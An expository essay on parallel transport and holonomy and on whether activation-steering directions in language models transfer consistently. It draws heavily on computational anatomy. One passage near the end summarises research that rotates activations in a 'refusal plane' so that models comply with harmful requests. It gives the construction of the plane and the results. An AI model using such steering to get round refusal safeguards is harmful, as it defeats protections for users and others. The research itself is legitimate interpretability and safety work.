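Holonomy is the change in a vector after it is transported around a loop, and the holonomy group at x consists of the maps produced by all loops from x. In 1953 Warren Ambrose and Isadore Singer proved that the infinitesimal rotations in this group are exactly the span of the curvature maps R(X, Y), taken at every point that a path from x can reach and transported back to x along every such path. Curvature far from x can therefore affect transport around a loop from x if the loop reaches that far. *Curveball Steering* uses 20 coordinates.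 In 20 dimensions there are 190 independent planes in which a vector could rotate, and curvature may act in all or only a few of them.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

Full consistency means that for any two points x and y, every route gives the same map P, and so the same answer for every vector. This is equivalent to the condition that every loop gives the identity map. Suppose two routes α and β lead from x to y. Going out along α and back along β is a loop at x, and transport around it is

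P(β)⁻¹ P(α)

If this is the identity, then P(α) = P(β). Conversely, suppose transport between any two points is the same along every path. A loop at x and the constant path at x both start and end at x, so transport around the loop must also be the identity.

A single steering direction u may need only a weaker condition. Single-vector consistency means that transporting u gives the same result along every route. By the same argument, this holds exactly when every loop returns u to itself. Transport then extends u to a steering field over the whole connected manifold. This field is constant with respect to the connection, so R(X, Y)u = 0 at every point.

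In three dimensions, one direction can be carried consistently even when others cannot. Suppose activations vary over a sphere and also along a straight line at right angles to it, which might represent intensity. Parallel transport keeps the intensity direction the same by every route, but rotates directions along the sphere by an amount that depends on the route. On an ordinary two-sided surface, consistency for one direction implies consistency for all of them, because transport around any loop rotates the tangent plane, and a rotation of a plane that fixes one non-zero vector fixes every vector.

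Transport is approximately consistent in a bounded region if routes within it agree to within some tolerance. On a surface without holes, the loop law implies that a loop that doesn't cross itself turns a vector by at most the total of |K| over the region. On a sphere, a tolerance of 20° therefore allows a cap that extends 19.2° from its centre. On the earth, this cap would extend about 2,100 km in each direction and cover 2.8% of the surface. The definition also has to limit the routes, because ten circuits of a loop turn a vector ten times as far as one.

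Every smooth manifold meets this condition in a small enough region, because the angle shrinks with the enclosed area. A claim of approximate consistency is therefore informative only if the region is as large as the one in which the model will operate.

### Six test surfaces

| Manifold | Intrinsic curvature | Effect of a loop on a tangent vector | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | None possible | None | Full |
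| Cylinder | Zero | None | Full |
| Flat torus | Zero | None | Full |
| Cone without its tip | Zero | A turn, if the loop goes round the tip | Full on pieces that do not surround the tip |
| Flat Möbius band | Zero | Reversal of the direction across the band, after one circuit | For the direction along the band only |
| Sphere | 1/R² | A turn equal to the enclosed area divided by R² | Approximate, in small regions |

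On a circle, forwards stays forwards, so every loop gives the identity.

A vector pointing around a cylinder's axis turns through 360° in the surrounding space during one circuit, but it stays constant on the unrolled strip.

The flat torus, the set of points (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b) in four dimensions, extends this to two cycles. If a model stored weekdays on one circle and months on another, in perpendicular planes, the combinations would lie on such a surface. Its metric is the same everywhere in the coordinates a and b, so the Christoffel symbols are zero and parallel transport around any loop returns both the "next day" and "next month" directions unchanged. A doughnut in three dimensions has the same two cycles but isn't flat. Suppose a patch of its surface spans 30° of the ring and extends from the outermost circle to the top. Parallel transport around the patch's edge turns a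 vector by 30°. The corresponding patch on the inner side turns it by 30° the other way, because the curvature there is negative.

The cone shows why measuring curvature point by point isn't enough. Cutting a quarter out of a paper disc and joining the edges makes a cone that is flat everywhere except at the tip. Carrying a vector around a small loop away from the tip leaves it unchanged, but carrying it once around the tip turns it by 90°. Stoytchev treats all the curvature as concentrated at the tip. If the activations avoided the tip, every local measurement would give zero curvature, but carrying a vector along routes on opposite sides of the tip would still give different results. Zero curvature guarantees that transport is the same along every route only if every loop can shrink to a point without leaving the manifold.

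A Möbius band, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends, is also flat. After one circuit, the direction along the band comes back unchanged, but the direction across it comes back reversed. Suppose a steering direction across the band is carried to the same point by two routes that together make one circuit. The two resulting vectors would have a cosine of −1, the largest disagreement possible, so one would increase a behaviour and the other would decrease it. Local measurements of curvature would not detect this disagreement.

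A sphere has no continuous tangent field that is non-zero everywhere, so any tangent steering field on a whole sphere must vanish or jump somewhere, whether it is built by parallel transport or fitted another way. *What is differential geometry* (2020) relates the turning of a field around a loop to the curvature the loop encloses, which leads to a short proof that no such non-zero field exists.

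Suppose such a field exists. As we travel around a loop with the enclosed region on our left, we can measure the total angle the field turns anticlockwise relative to a transported vector. The field returns to its starting value, while the transported vector turns anticlockwise by the enclosed curvature, so this angle is minus the enclosed curvature, up to whole turns. The angle is close to zero for a tiny loop and cannot jump by a whole turn as the loop grows smoothly, so it equals minus the enclosed curvature exactly. Growing a loop from the north pole to the equator therefore gives −360° for travelling the equator eastwards, and growing one from the south pole gives −360° for travelling it westwards. But reversing the direction of travel must reverse the sign of the angle, so the field cannot exist.

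Real activations may well cover only part of a sphere, and then the obstacle disappears, because a sphere missing even one point has continuous non-zero tangent fields. Parallel transport on such a sphere still depends on the route.

### Curves and the directions that point off them

Most of the concepts that researchers have traced through activation space form curves, and curves cannot have tangent holonomy. Finding that tangent directions are transported consistently along the curve for the days of the week would therefore be no evidence about whether steering directions are consistent in general. A test needs a manifold with at least two dimensions, or a direction that is not tangent to the curve.

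Suppose a direction makes an answer more formal without moving it through the week. At each point of a curve in three dimensions, the directions at right angles to the curve form a plane, the normal space. The projection recipe still works: differentiate, then project onto the normal space instead of the tangent space. Harland shows that the resulting transport depends on the curve's torsion τ, the rate at which it twists out of its own plane. A closed curve of length L turns normal vectors by its total torsion

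T = ∫₀ᴸ τ ds

Suppose a wire runs one unit east, one unit north and one unit up, then straight back to its start, with slightly rounded corners. A normal vector turns with the wire at each corner and stays fixed on the straight parts. If it starts pointing north, it comes back 60° away from north, with a cosine of 0.50. The torsion formula needs care here, because *Characterization of Spherical and Plane Curves Using Rotation Minimizing Frames* (2017) notes that torsion may be undefined where a curve stops bending, but the transport is still well defined.

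Closed curves in a plane have no torsion, so a normal vector carried around the idealised weekday circle returns unrotated. Closed curves on an ordinary sphere can have torsion, but their total torsion is always zero. *Differential Geometry of Rotation Minimizing Frames, Spherical Curves, and Quantum Mechanics* (2018) explains that this is because the direction pointing out from the centre of the sphere is parallel in the normal spaces, so it returns to itself. Since the normal spaces are two-dimensional, the other directions must return as well.

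This argument does not carry over to activation space, even for activations rescaled to the same norm. In four dimensions, a curve has three normal directions at each point. If the curve lies on a sphere, the outward direction still returns to itself, but the other two can rotate around it. *Total torsion of three-dimensional lines of curvature* (Raffaelli, 2023) extends results of this kind to higher dimensions, but only for curves that have a single torsion, no further twisting, and a special position on a surface.

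For manifolds of two or more dimensions, the corresponding quantity is the curvature of the normal spaces. *Holography of Higher Codimension Submanifolds* (2024) states that this curvature is zero exactly when, around every point, there is a full set of perpendicular normal directions that do not rotate into one another.

Normal holonomy also requires a closed curve. On a curve with two ends, such as those for letters and ages, a direction can only return to its starting point along the same path, which undoes any rotation from the way out. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted closed curves for weekdays and months in 64 dimensions. These curves need not lie in a plane, so a direction such as formality could come back rotated after one full loop.

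## Parallel transport in computational anatomy and shape analysis

Computational anatomy is the mathematical study of how organs vary between people and change over time. A change in one patient's brain is a direction at one point in a space of shapes. To compare patients, researchers need the corresponding direction at another point, usually an average brain. They have used parallel transport to find it since about 2007. They have fast algorithms, error bounds and results from hundreds of patients, but they have also found cases in which an accurate transport gave an anatomically wrong result.

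### The same disease in different brains

Suppose researchers scan a group of people with Alzheimer's disease twice, a year apart, and want to know the average change. For each person, they compute a smooth warp that maps the first scan onto the second, a step called registration. They can't average these warps directly, because the same position in space may fall in the hippocampus of one brain and in a fluid-filled ventricle of another. They first have to bring every warp to a common template.

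Carrying the changes measured in a patient over to the template takes another registration, from the patient to the template. *Efficient Parallel Transport of Deformations in Time Series of Images* (Lorenzi and Pennec, 2013) points out that differences between people are often about ten times as large as the changes within one person. A small distortion on the way to the template could therefore hide the effect of the disease.

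A single number at each place, such as the local change in volume, is easy to carry from a patient to the template because it can be copied from the matching place. A displacement is harder to carry because it also has a direction. If tissue moves 1 mm to the left in a patient whose brain is wider than the template and tilted differently, the corresponding movement in the template could reasonably be shorter and point in a different direction. Lorenzi and Pennec note that there is no unique way to carry vectors, so researchers have to choose a rule.

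### Turning shapes into points

The simplest shape spaces use landmarks, points that an expert can find on every specimen. In Kendall shape space, a shape is what remains of a set of landmarks after removing position, size and rotation. Guigui, Maignant and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel Transport on Kendall Shape Spaces*, write k landmarks in m dimensions as an m × k matrix. Subtracting the average landmark removes position. Dividing the matrix by its norm removes size and leaves a point on a unit sphere of dimension m(k − 1) − 1. Treating all rotated copies of a configuration as the same shape removes rotation. For triangles in a plane, the result is a two-dimensional sphere of radius ½.

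A tangent vector in this space is a small movement of the landmarks, minus any part that only rotates the whole configuration. To find the geodesic between two shapes, one rotates the second to match the first as closely as possible (Procrustes alignment), then follows the great circle between them. The exponential and logarithm maps are therefore almost as simple as on a sphere.

Simple formulas for geodesics don't guarantee a simple formula for parallel transport, which is harder. A vector with no rotational part can acquire one as it moves over the sphere. Removing that part only at the end gives the wrong answer, so it has to be removed continuously along the path.

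Whole organs need a richer description. Large Deformation Diffeomorphic Metric Mapping (LDDMM) represents a shape by the smooth flow that deforms a template into it. The flow is reversible, so tissue never tears or folds. In the version used by Louis, Bône and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel transport in shape analysis*, control points cₖ spread through the volume drive the flow. Each has a vector μₖ, called its momentum, and the velocity at a position x is

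v(x) = Σₖ exp(−‖x − cₖ‖² / 2σ²) μₖ

where σ sets how far each control point's influence reaches. The metric measures the energy of the flow:

‖v‖² = Σᵢⱼ exp(−‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² / 2σ²) μᵢ·μⱼ

A geodesic is a flow that uses as little energy as possible. Its starting control points and momenta determine the whole flow, so a single tangent vector, the initial velocity v₀, can represent a year of change in a patient's brain.

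To compute the exponential map, one runs the flow forwards. The logarithm map requires a search for a flow that deforms the template T into the target S, usually by minimising

‖S − φ(T)‖² + α²‖v₀‖²

where φ(T) is the deformed template. The second term keeps the deformation small and smooth, so the match is never quite exact.

Lorenzi and Pennec use a faster alternative, in which the velocity at each position stays constant over time. These stationary velocity fields also produce geodesics, but the connection that defines them generally does not come from a metric. Researchers can therefore transport a change without defining a length that the transport must preserve.

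### Schild's ladder

Solving the transport equation directly requires the Christoffel symbols. Louis and colleagues worked with about 3,000 control points, or 9,000 coordinates, which would require 729 billion symbols. Ladder methods avoid computing these symbols by building small parallelograms out of geodesics. Alfred Schild devised the first ladder method in 1970, and physicists used it in the theory of gravitation.

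In Guigui and Pennec's description of one rung, v is the vector to transport from a point x, and w is a short step along the path.

1. Follow the geodesic along v to a point a, and the geodesic along w to the next point on the path, y.
2. Find the midpoint m of the geodesic from a to y.
3. Follow the geodesic from x to m, then continue for the same distance again, to a point z.
4. Take the logarithm from y to z. This vector approximates the transport of v.

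In flat space, x, a, z and y are the corners of a parallelogram and the result is exact. In a curved space, Guigui and Pennec found that the leading error of one rung is ½R(w, v)v, where R is the Riemann curvature tensor.

Suppose a vector v on the globe starts at the equator, points north and spans 30° of arc, and we carry it 30° east along the equator. True transport leaves it pointing north. One rung of Schild's ladder gives a vector of the right length that points 8.2° too far east.

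Dividing the path into ten steps of 3° barely helps, and the final vector is still about 8° off. The error of each rung is proportional to w, so each of the ten shorter steps contributes about a tenth of the original error. Guigui and Pennec proved that the remedy is to shrink v as well. If there are n steps, one divides v by nᵅ before the first rung and multiplies the result by nᵅ after the last. For large enough n, the total error is then at most

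τ/nᵅ + β/n²

where τ depends on the curvature and β on how quickly the curvature changes (this α is unrelated to the one in the registration formula). They recommend α = 2, which makes the error fall with the square of the number of steps. Earlier researchers had thought that it fell only in proportion to the number of steps. In the globe example, ten steps with α = 2 reduce the error from 8.2° to 0.08°.

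The proof assumes a Levi-Civita connection and a path made of geodesics. Each parallelogram must also be small enough for its midpoint and logarithms to be unambiguous.

### The pole ladder

Lorenzi and Pennec simplified the construction by using the path itself as a diagonal of the parallelogram. Pennec (2018), in *Parallel Transport with Pole Ladder*, gives the steps for carrying a vector u from p to q along a geodesic:

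1. Find the midpoint m of the path.
2. Follow the geodesic from p along u to a point p′.
3. Follow the geodesic from p′ to m, then continue for the same distance again, to a point q′.
4. Take the logarithm from q to q′ and reverse its sign.

The path from a patient to the template is the same for every scan of that patient, so a long series of scans needs only one extra diagonal for each scan. The pole ladder is also more accurate. If v is now the vector from m to q, Pennec's formula for the leading error of one rung is

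(1/12) [ (∇ᵥR)(u, v)(5u − 2v) + (∇ᵤR)(u, v)(v − 2u) ]

where ∇ᵥR is the change in the curvature tensor in the direction v. The curvature itself does not appear, only its rate of change. With suitable scaling, the error over a whole path again falls with the square of the number of steps.

Pennec proved that the error vanishes, as the formula suggests, on manifolds where the curvature stays constant under parallel transport. These include the symmetric spaces, in which reversing every geodesic through a point leaves the geometry unchanged. Flat spaces and spheres are symmetric, so one rung of the pole ladder is exact on them.

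The reason can be seen on a globe, where reversing every geodesic through a point is the same as turning the globe by 180° about the axis through that point. To carry a vector along the equator from 0° to 90° east, the pole ladder makes a half-turn about the midpoint at 45° east. The change of sign in the last step is equivalent to another half-turn, about the endpoint at 90° east. Together they rotate the globe by 90° about its polar axis, so a vector on the equator keeps its compass direction exactly.

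The shape space of planar triangles is symmetric, but most useful shape spaces are not. In simulations with four or six landmarks in three dimensions, Guigui and colleagues found that the pole ladder's error fell in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, while the error of a simple step-by-step solution of the transport equation fell only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

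LDDMM spaces are not symmetric either. Guigui, Jia and colleagues (2019) measured the departure from symmetry on the hearts of 138 people in *Symmetric Algorithmic Components for Shape Analysis with Diffeomorphisms*. In a symmetric space, reflecting a shape through the patient's heart and then through the midpoint between that heart and the template gives the same result as reflecting it through the midpoint and then through the template. The distance between the two results therefore measures how much the curvature changes.

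| Weight on smoothness (α²) | Departure from symmetry | Remaining mismatch between template and patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 mm | 0.23 mm |
| 1 | 0.58 mm | 0.41 mm |
| 1,089 | under 0.01 mm | 5.61 mm |

With the largest weight, the space was almost perfectly symmetric, but only because the flow hardly deformed the template. The geometry depended on this weight, which the researchers had to choose, and a simpler geometry described the hearts less well.

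### Transport from spreading geodesics

Both ladders need logarithms, and in LDDMM every logarithm is a search. Louis and colleagues avoid logarithms by using Jacobi fields, which describe how neighbouring geodesics spread apart. To transport a vector w along a geodesic, they launch a second geodesic from the same point, with a small multiple εw added to its velocity. Let J(h) be the gap between the two geodesics after a short time h, divided by ε. Then the transported vector is

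P(w) = J(h)/h + O(h²)

On a globe of radius 1, two geodesics from the same point spread apart in proportion to sin h instead of h, where h is the distance travelled. After a 10° step, the estimate for a vector at right angles to the path therefore points the right way but is 0.5% too short. Louis and colleagues correct such errors after every step by restoring the vector's length and its angle to the path.

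In practice they compute one geodesic on each side of the path and take the difference. Computing the Jacobi field takes four evaluations of the flow equations per step, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the dimension. Solving a system of linear equations to recover the momenta takes the most computation. In their 9,000-dimensional example, a step took 4.26 seconds. The error, measured against their computation with the most steps, was below 5% with 15 steps and below 1% with 25.

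The scheme's error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so it falls more slowly than the error of the ladders. Guigui and Pennec showed that the scheme is closely related to Schild's ladder, but that its individual steps differ too much for rescaling the vector to give it the same accuracy. It is most useful when exponentials are easy to compute and logarithms are not.

### Changes in the brain

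Lorenzi and Pennec applied the pole ladder to 135 people with Alzheimer's disease, each scanned twice, a year apart. They transported each person's change to a template and averaged the results. In the average, the ventricles expanded and tissue in the temporal lobes and hippocampi shrank, as expected in the disease. Statistical maps of volume change agreed with those from the older method, which copies a single number at each location. Transport therefore lost little information about where the changes occur, and it kept their directions.

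In *Longitudinal Analysis of Image Time Series with Diffeomorphic Deformations*, Hadj-Hamou, Lorenzi and colleagues (2016) used those directions to compare 64 people with Alzheimer's disease with 72 healthy people. Each person had two to five scans. After transport with the pole ladder, the groups differed significantly in 17.5 cm³ of the brain when tested on volume change alone, and in 41.0 cm³ when tested on the full vectors. For example, the caudate nuclei, which lie deep in the brain, moved differently in the two groups but did not differ significantly in volume change.

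The larger region isn't evidence of better transport, because the vector test also responds to tissue that neighbouring changes have pushed aside. But the test does require some way of carrying vectors to the template.

Predicting later scans is a more demanding test. Louis and colleagues studied 71 people who eventually developed Alzheimer's disease, and modelled the decline of one of them, the reference patient, as a geodesic. They transported the difference between this patient and another person along the geodesic, which gave a parallel course of decline for the other person. They also adjusted the timing using memory and other cognitive tests. The predictions covered three deep brain structures, and the researchers repeated the experiment with a second reference patient.

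| Time since first scan | Overlap with the real structures, using transport | Overlap if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 2 years | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| 3 years | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| 4 years | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| 6 years | 0.756 | 0.706 |
| 8 years | 0.730 | 0.636 |

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. Transport did significantly better than the baseline from the third year onwards. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that the disease has no effect, but a badly wrong direction in 9,000 dimensions would have done worse than predicting no change.

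### Hearts of different sizes

A much clearer warning comes from *Cardiac Motion Modeling with Parallel Transport and Shape Splines* (2021), which used LDDMM to study the motion of the right ventricle in 314 patients, using surfaces taken from ultrasound recordings. Excess pressure or blood volume had changed the ventricle's shape in some patients, and the aim was to separate differences in motion from differences in shape.

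Parallel transport worked poorly when the patients' ventricles differed greatly in volume. It preserves length, so deformations from large hearts kept their full size and were too big for the template.

A spherical heart gives a feel for the error. Doctors measure pumping by the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat. If a sphere of radius 1 ejects half its volume, its wall moves inwards by 0.21. A heart with twice the volume has a radius of 1.26, and its wall must move by 0.26 to eject the same share. Moving the smaller heart's wall by 0.26 would raise its ejection fraction from 50% to 59%. (LDDMM measures the energy of a flow rather than the movement of the wall, so this is only an analogy.)

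After transport, the researchers scaled each deformation to preserve the patient's own ejection fraction. This changed the length of the transported vector but not its direction.

The necessary scaling had a simple relationship with heart volume. *Parallel transport, a central tool in geometric statistics for computational anatomy* (2022) therefore changes the metric itself to separate changes in volume from the rest of the deformation. The paper suggests that transport could help researchers choose metrics from data.

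*Riemannian metrics for statistics on shapes* similarly argues that, for growing or shrinking tissue, transport has to preserve local growth and decay, which requires at minimum that overall scale not matter. In the heart study, the transport preserved exactly what the metric measured, but equal lengths in the metric did not mean equal pumping.

### Rival ways to carry a deformation

Parallel transport has always had alternatives, and Fiot, Raguet and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Longitudinal deformation models, spatial regularizations and learning strategies to quantify Alzheimer's disease* that there was still no consensus on which method to use.

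One alternative is conjugation. If ψ is the deformation from the patient to the template and φ is the patient's change over a year, the change in the template is

ψ ∘ φ ∘ ψ⁻¹

This method maps the template to the patient, applies the change, and maps the result back. For steering, this would mean moving an activation into the region where the steering vector was fitted, adding the vector, and moving the result back. Reorientation is simpler. It multiplies each displacement by the matrix of first derivatives of ψ, which turns and stretches the displacement the same way ψ turns and stretches the tissue around it.

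Fiot and colleagues chose coadjoint transport for a study of the hippocampus in 103 people. This method carries the momentum P, which in their version of LDDMM is one number at each place:

P̃(x) = det(Dψ⁻¹(x)) P(ψ⁻¹(x))

where Dψ⁻¹ is the matrix of first derivatives of ψ⁻¹. The determinant compensates for stretching, so the total momentum stays the same. They gave two reasons for preferring it to parallel transport. It preserves changes in volume when deformations are small, and it depends only on the final deformation ψ, whereas parallel transport also depends on the path from patient to template. These are theoretical arguments, though, and they did not compare the results of the different methods.

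Lorenzi and Pennec did make such a comparison. They scaled the expansion of one patient's ventricles to four sizes and carried each version to five other brains. They measured how much the ventricles expanded in each new brain. The averages for the largest expansion were as follows.

| Method | Volume relative to the start | Outward shift of the ventricle walls |
|---|---|---|
| Original patient | 1.106 | 1.03 |
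| Copying one number for each place | 1.100 | 1.03 |
| Pole ladder | 1.086 | 0.93 |
| Schild's ladder | 1.130 | 1.47 |
| Reorientation | 1.020 | 1.26 |
| Conjugation | 1.063 | 0.38 |

Among the methods that carry vectors, the pole ladder came closest to the original shift, and conjugation lost more than half of it. The two ladders were about equally close when measured by volume. But methods score better in this comparison if they preserve the expansion of the ventricles, which parallel transport does not guarantee.

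Numerical errors probably also explain some of the differences. The two ladders approximate the same transport, yet Schild's ladder gave a shift more than 1.5 times as large as the other's. For stationary velocity fields, Lorenzi and Pennec show that one rung of either ladder is itself a conjugation by half of the deformation to the template. In a separate test, they transported the shrinking of a ball onto an ellipsoid. The result was noisy with a single large step and smooth with 16 small ones.

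*Comparison of Different Parallel Transport Methods for the Study of Deformations* (Piras, Guigui and Varano, 2024) later tested several methods on heart data that included the left ventricles of 82 healthy people and 21 people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A transport based on thin-plate splines, a standard way to interpolate smooth deformations between landmarks, clearly outperformed ordinary LDDMM. A modified LDDMM that allows for differences in size performed about as well as the splines. Changing the metric thus removed most of the disadvantage, which agrees with the earlier heart study.

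### What activation space lacks

Researchers in computational anatomy choose their metric before they transport anything. The metric of Kendall shape space follows from the decision to ignore position, size and rotation, and the LDDMM metric comes from a formula with a few adjustable settings. Once the metric is fixed, the exponential map is either a short formula or the solution of known equations. For a language model, researchers start with a set of activations and have to estimate the manifold, and they have no agreed metric for it. Errors in that estimate would affect every geodesic in a ladder.

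Anatomists can also check their results against measurements that do not depend on the transport. A heart's ejection fraction is the same whatever metric researchers use, and a later scan shows whether a predicted decline took place. Researchers could tell that the transported heart deformations were too large only because they had such a measurement. For steering, the nearest equivalent is the model's behaviour after researchers add the transported vector, but this check is useful only if they can score that behaviour at the new point.

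The anatomical studies provide less evidence about whether transport gives the same result along every route. They normally carry each patient's change along one geodesic to one template, so the route is chosen by convention. Their success shows that transport along a sensible route can be useful, even in thousands of dimensions, but they did not test whether carrying the same change through different intermediate brains gives the same result.

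Finally, a change in anatomy is already a tangent vector, because both scans show real shapes and the geodesic between them stays within the space of shapes. The difference between two average activations may not be tangent to the representation space.

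## What kind of object a steering direction is

Parallel transport moves tangent vectors, so it can carry a steering direction across a curved space only if that direction is a tangent vector or can be converted into one. Researchers steer with at least five kinds of object: the difference between two average activations, the velocity of a concept along a surface, the gradient of a probe, a steering field, and a rotation of activation space. In flat space all five can reduce to the same list of numbers, but on a curved surface they change differently from point to point.

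### Five ways to go east

Suppose the concept is longitude, measured in radians on a globe of radius 1. Each object in the table represents "further east", and the table shows it at two points on the same meridian, first on the equator and then at latitude 60°.

| Object | Size on the equator | Size at latitude 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement between two points 30° of longitude apart | 0.52 | 0.26 |
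| Velocity of the longitude coordinate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of a probe that reads longitude | 1 | 2 |
| Field of unit vectors pointing east | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation about the polar axis (distance moved per radian) | 1 | 0.5 |

Parallel transport up the meridian keeps an eastward vector pointing east and keeps its length, so here it agrees only with the field of unit vectors.

A displacement is defined by two points and, on a curved manifold, is generally not tangent at either. On the weekday circle, the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 25.7° away from the tangent at Monday, and is parallel to the tangent only at the midpoint of the arc. The line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95, but its component along the tangent at Monday is only 0.43, so projecting it onto the tangent would discard most of it. The logarithm map instead gives a tangent vector of length 2.69, which parallel transport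 can carry, provided both averages lie on the manifold. Without transport, one would have to estimate the difference again near y.

The displacement needed to reach a target can also vary in flat space. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, assume that every concept has one fixed direction. For an activation r, their ideal steering vector is r_c − r, where r_c is an activation that produces fluent text expressing the concept. This difference also contains other concepts, in proportions that vary between inputs. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the ideal one can therefore succeed or fail depending on which way they deviate, and they argue that one can't tell from difference vectors alone which deviations help. So a vector working at x and failing at y doesn't show that the space is curved.

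A velocity is already a tangent vector. On a surface with coordinates z₁ and z₂, the velocity of z₁ is the derivative of the point with respect to z₁ while z₂ stays fixed, and one can evaluate the same derivative at y. This velocity depends on the choice of z₂. In the number experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, raising the mean at a fixed standard deviation gives a different direction from raising it at a fixed ratio of standard deviation to mean.

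A probe takes an activation and returns a number. Its gradient r is a covector, which gives the change in that number for a small displacement v as r·v. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) calls the covector that measures a feature a reader and the displacement that changes it a writer. The two need not have the same coordinates. Converting a reader r into the direction of steepest increase requires a metric G, and the direction is G⁻¹r.

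A change of coordinates shows why the difference matters. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that one can multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix A and cancel the change in the next layer's weights, so that the network's outputs stay the same. The steering vector v then becomes Av, while the probe's weights r must become (A⁻¹)ᵀr to give the same readings. Suppose A doubles the first of two coordinates. A steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) become (0.5, 1). Although the two networks behave identically, steering each with its probe's weights gives interventions that are 31° apart in the original coordinates.

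On the globe, a radian of longitude covers half as much distance at latitude 60° as on the equator. The velocity of a point whose longitude changes at a fixed rate is therefore half as large there, and the gradient of longitude is twice as large. Adding 0.1 times the gradient raises the longitude by 0.1 radians on the equator but by about 0.4 radians at latitude 60°.

A steering field already assigns a direction at y, so no direction has to be carried there from another point. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), for example, recomputes the direction at every step along a sphere. Transport is useful here only for testing whether the field is constant with respect to a particular connection.

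### Steering by rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, control refusal by rotating activations in a fixed plane. They compute a difference in means between 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts at many places in the network, and choose the difference that is most similar to the others. This gives the first axis of the plane. The second is the direction in which the differences vary most across the network, made perpendicular to the first. If Q projects an activation onto the plane, the two basic operations are

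rotation by a fixed angle φ: h → R_φ h

rotation to a target angle θ: h → h − Qh + ‖Qh‖ u_θ

where R_φ is the rotation matrix and u_θ is the unit vector at angle θ in the plane.

The matrix R_φ is the same for every activation, but the displacement it causes depends on the activation. A quarter-turn moves the point (1, 0) by (−1, 1) and the point (0, 1) by (−1, −1), and these displacements are perpendicular. With rotation to a target angle, the amount of rotation also depends on the starting point, and an activation already at that angle doesn't move.

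The researchers tried target angles at 10° intervals in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models mostly refused harmful requests along one arc of the circle and mostly complied along the opposite arc, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating activations in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models. These tests used a variant that rotates only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction. Without that restriction, the two smallest models often produced incoherent text.

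A rotation of the whole space is the same operation at every point, so it does not need to be transported. The experiments support using one plane for refusal, but they did not include a comparison with planes fitted separately in different regions. If different regions needed different planes, steering would require transporting the two vectors that span the plane, instead of a single vector.

Ordinary steering also becomes a rotation if one restores the activation's norm afterwards. Adding a unit vector to a unit-length activation halves the angle between them, so an activation 150° from the steering vector turns by 75° and one 30° from it turns by 15°. A constant vector in activation space therefore gives a vector field that varies across the sphere of rescaled activations.

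### "East" at latitude 60°

East is a well-defined direction everywhere on the globe except at the poles. A pilot who flies east around latitude 60° can identify east at every point, and it is the same direction on return as at the start. But a vector parallel transported along this route turns clockwise relative to the compass, by 360° × sin 60° = 311.8° over the full circuit.

| Longitude covered | Compass bearing of the transported vector | Cosine with east |
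|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° (east) | 1.00 |
| 90° | 168° | 0.21 |
| 180° | 246° | −0.91 |
| 270° | 324° | −0.59 |
| 360° | 42° | 0.67 |

Halfway round, the transported vector points nearly west. When it returns to its starting point, it is 48.2° away from east, which matches Stoytchev's formula for a circle of latitude.

The compass and the transport are both correct. "East" has the same meaning all along the route: the direction in which longitude increases at a fixed latitude. Parallel transport keeps a vector from turning within the surface, without using longitude. A concept can therefore have a consistent direction everywhere even though parallel transport depends on the route.

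The same vector can also have opposite effects on a concept at different points. On a flat plane, parallel transport leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged. If the concept is distance from the origin, this vector increases it at the point (1, 0), where it points away from the origin, and decreases it at the point (−1, 0), where it points towards the origin.

Finding holonomy in a language model would therefore not show that refusal lacks a consistent direction, and finding none would not show that a transported refusal vector still causes refusals. Testing either claim requires measuring the model's behaviour at y.

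One could instead choose a connection that treats east as the same direction at every point. *Differential Forms on Riemannian (Lorentzian) and Riemann-Cartan Structures* (2007) describes one, called the Nunes or navigator connection, in which a vector stays parallel if it keeps its angle to the lines of latitude as it moves. *Some Thoughts on Geometries and on the Nature of the Gravitational Field* (2009) shows that this connection has zero curvature on a sphere without its poles. However, it has torsion, so small parallelograms built from transported vectors don't close. Its straightest paths keep a constant compass bearing instead of following great circles.

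The same construction works for any set of fields that forms a basis at every point. As *Massive and massless particles in Mielke–Baekler geometries* (2026) explains, such a set defines a flat connection in which all its fields are parallel by definition. Researchers with 20 independent steering fields on a 20-dimensional manifold could therefore make all of them perfectly consistent, but this would not be evidence about the model, because the consistency would follow from the definition. Transport can predict a steering direction at a new point only if the connection is not defined by the directions it is supposed to predict.

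### The order of two interventions

An operator may want to steer a model in two ways at once, for example towards honesty and brevity. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a toolkit for combining steering methods, lists the order of the methods among the things to investigate. An order effect is a difference between the endpoints of two sequences of moves. It is separate from curvature, which can show up as holonomy, a change in a vector after transport around a loop.

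For small moves, the Lie bracket measures the order effect. If v and w are two steering fields in flat space, it is

[v, w](x) = Dw(x) v(x) − Dv(x) w(x)

where Dv and Dw are the matrices of first derivatives. The first term is the change in w as one moves along v, and the second is the change in v as one moves along w. *Infinitesimal Causality* (2026) gives a geometric version: follow v for a short time t, then w, then v backwards, then w backwards. The endpoint differs from the starting point by t²[v, w], plus smaller terms. Two constant vectors have a bracket of zero, so ordinary steering with two fixed vectors gives the same endpoint in either order.

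A shift and a rotation do not commute, even on a flat plane. Let v be the constant field (1, 0) and w the rotation field (−y, x). Their Lie bracket is (0, 1) at every point. Starting from (1, 0), a shift of one unit followed by a quarter-turn leads to (0, 2), but the quarter-turn followed by the shift leads to (1, 1). The order also matters when someone combines a fixed steering vector with a rotation in a plane that contains it.

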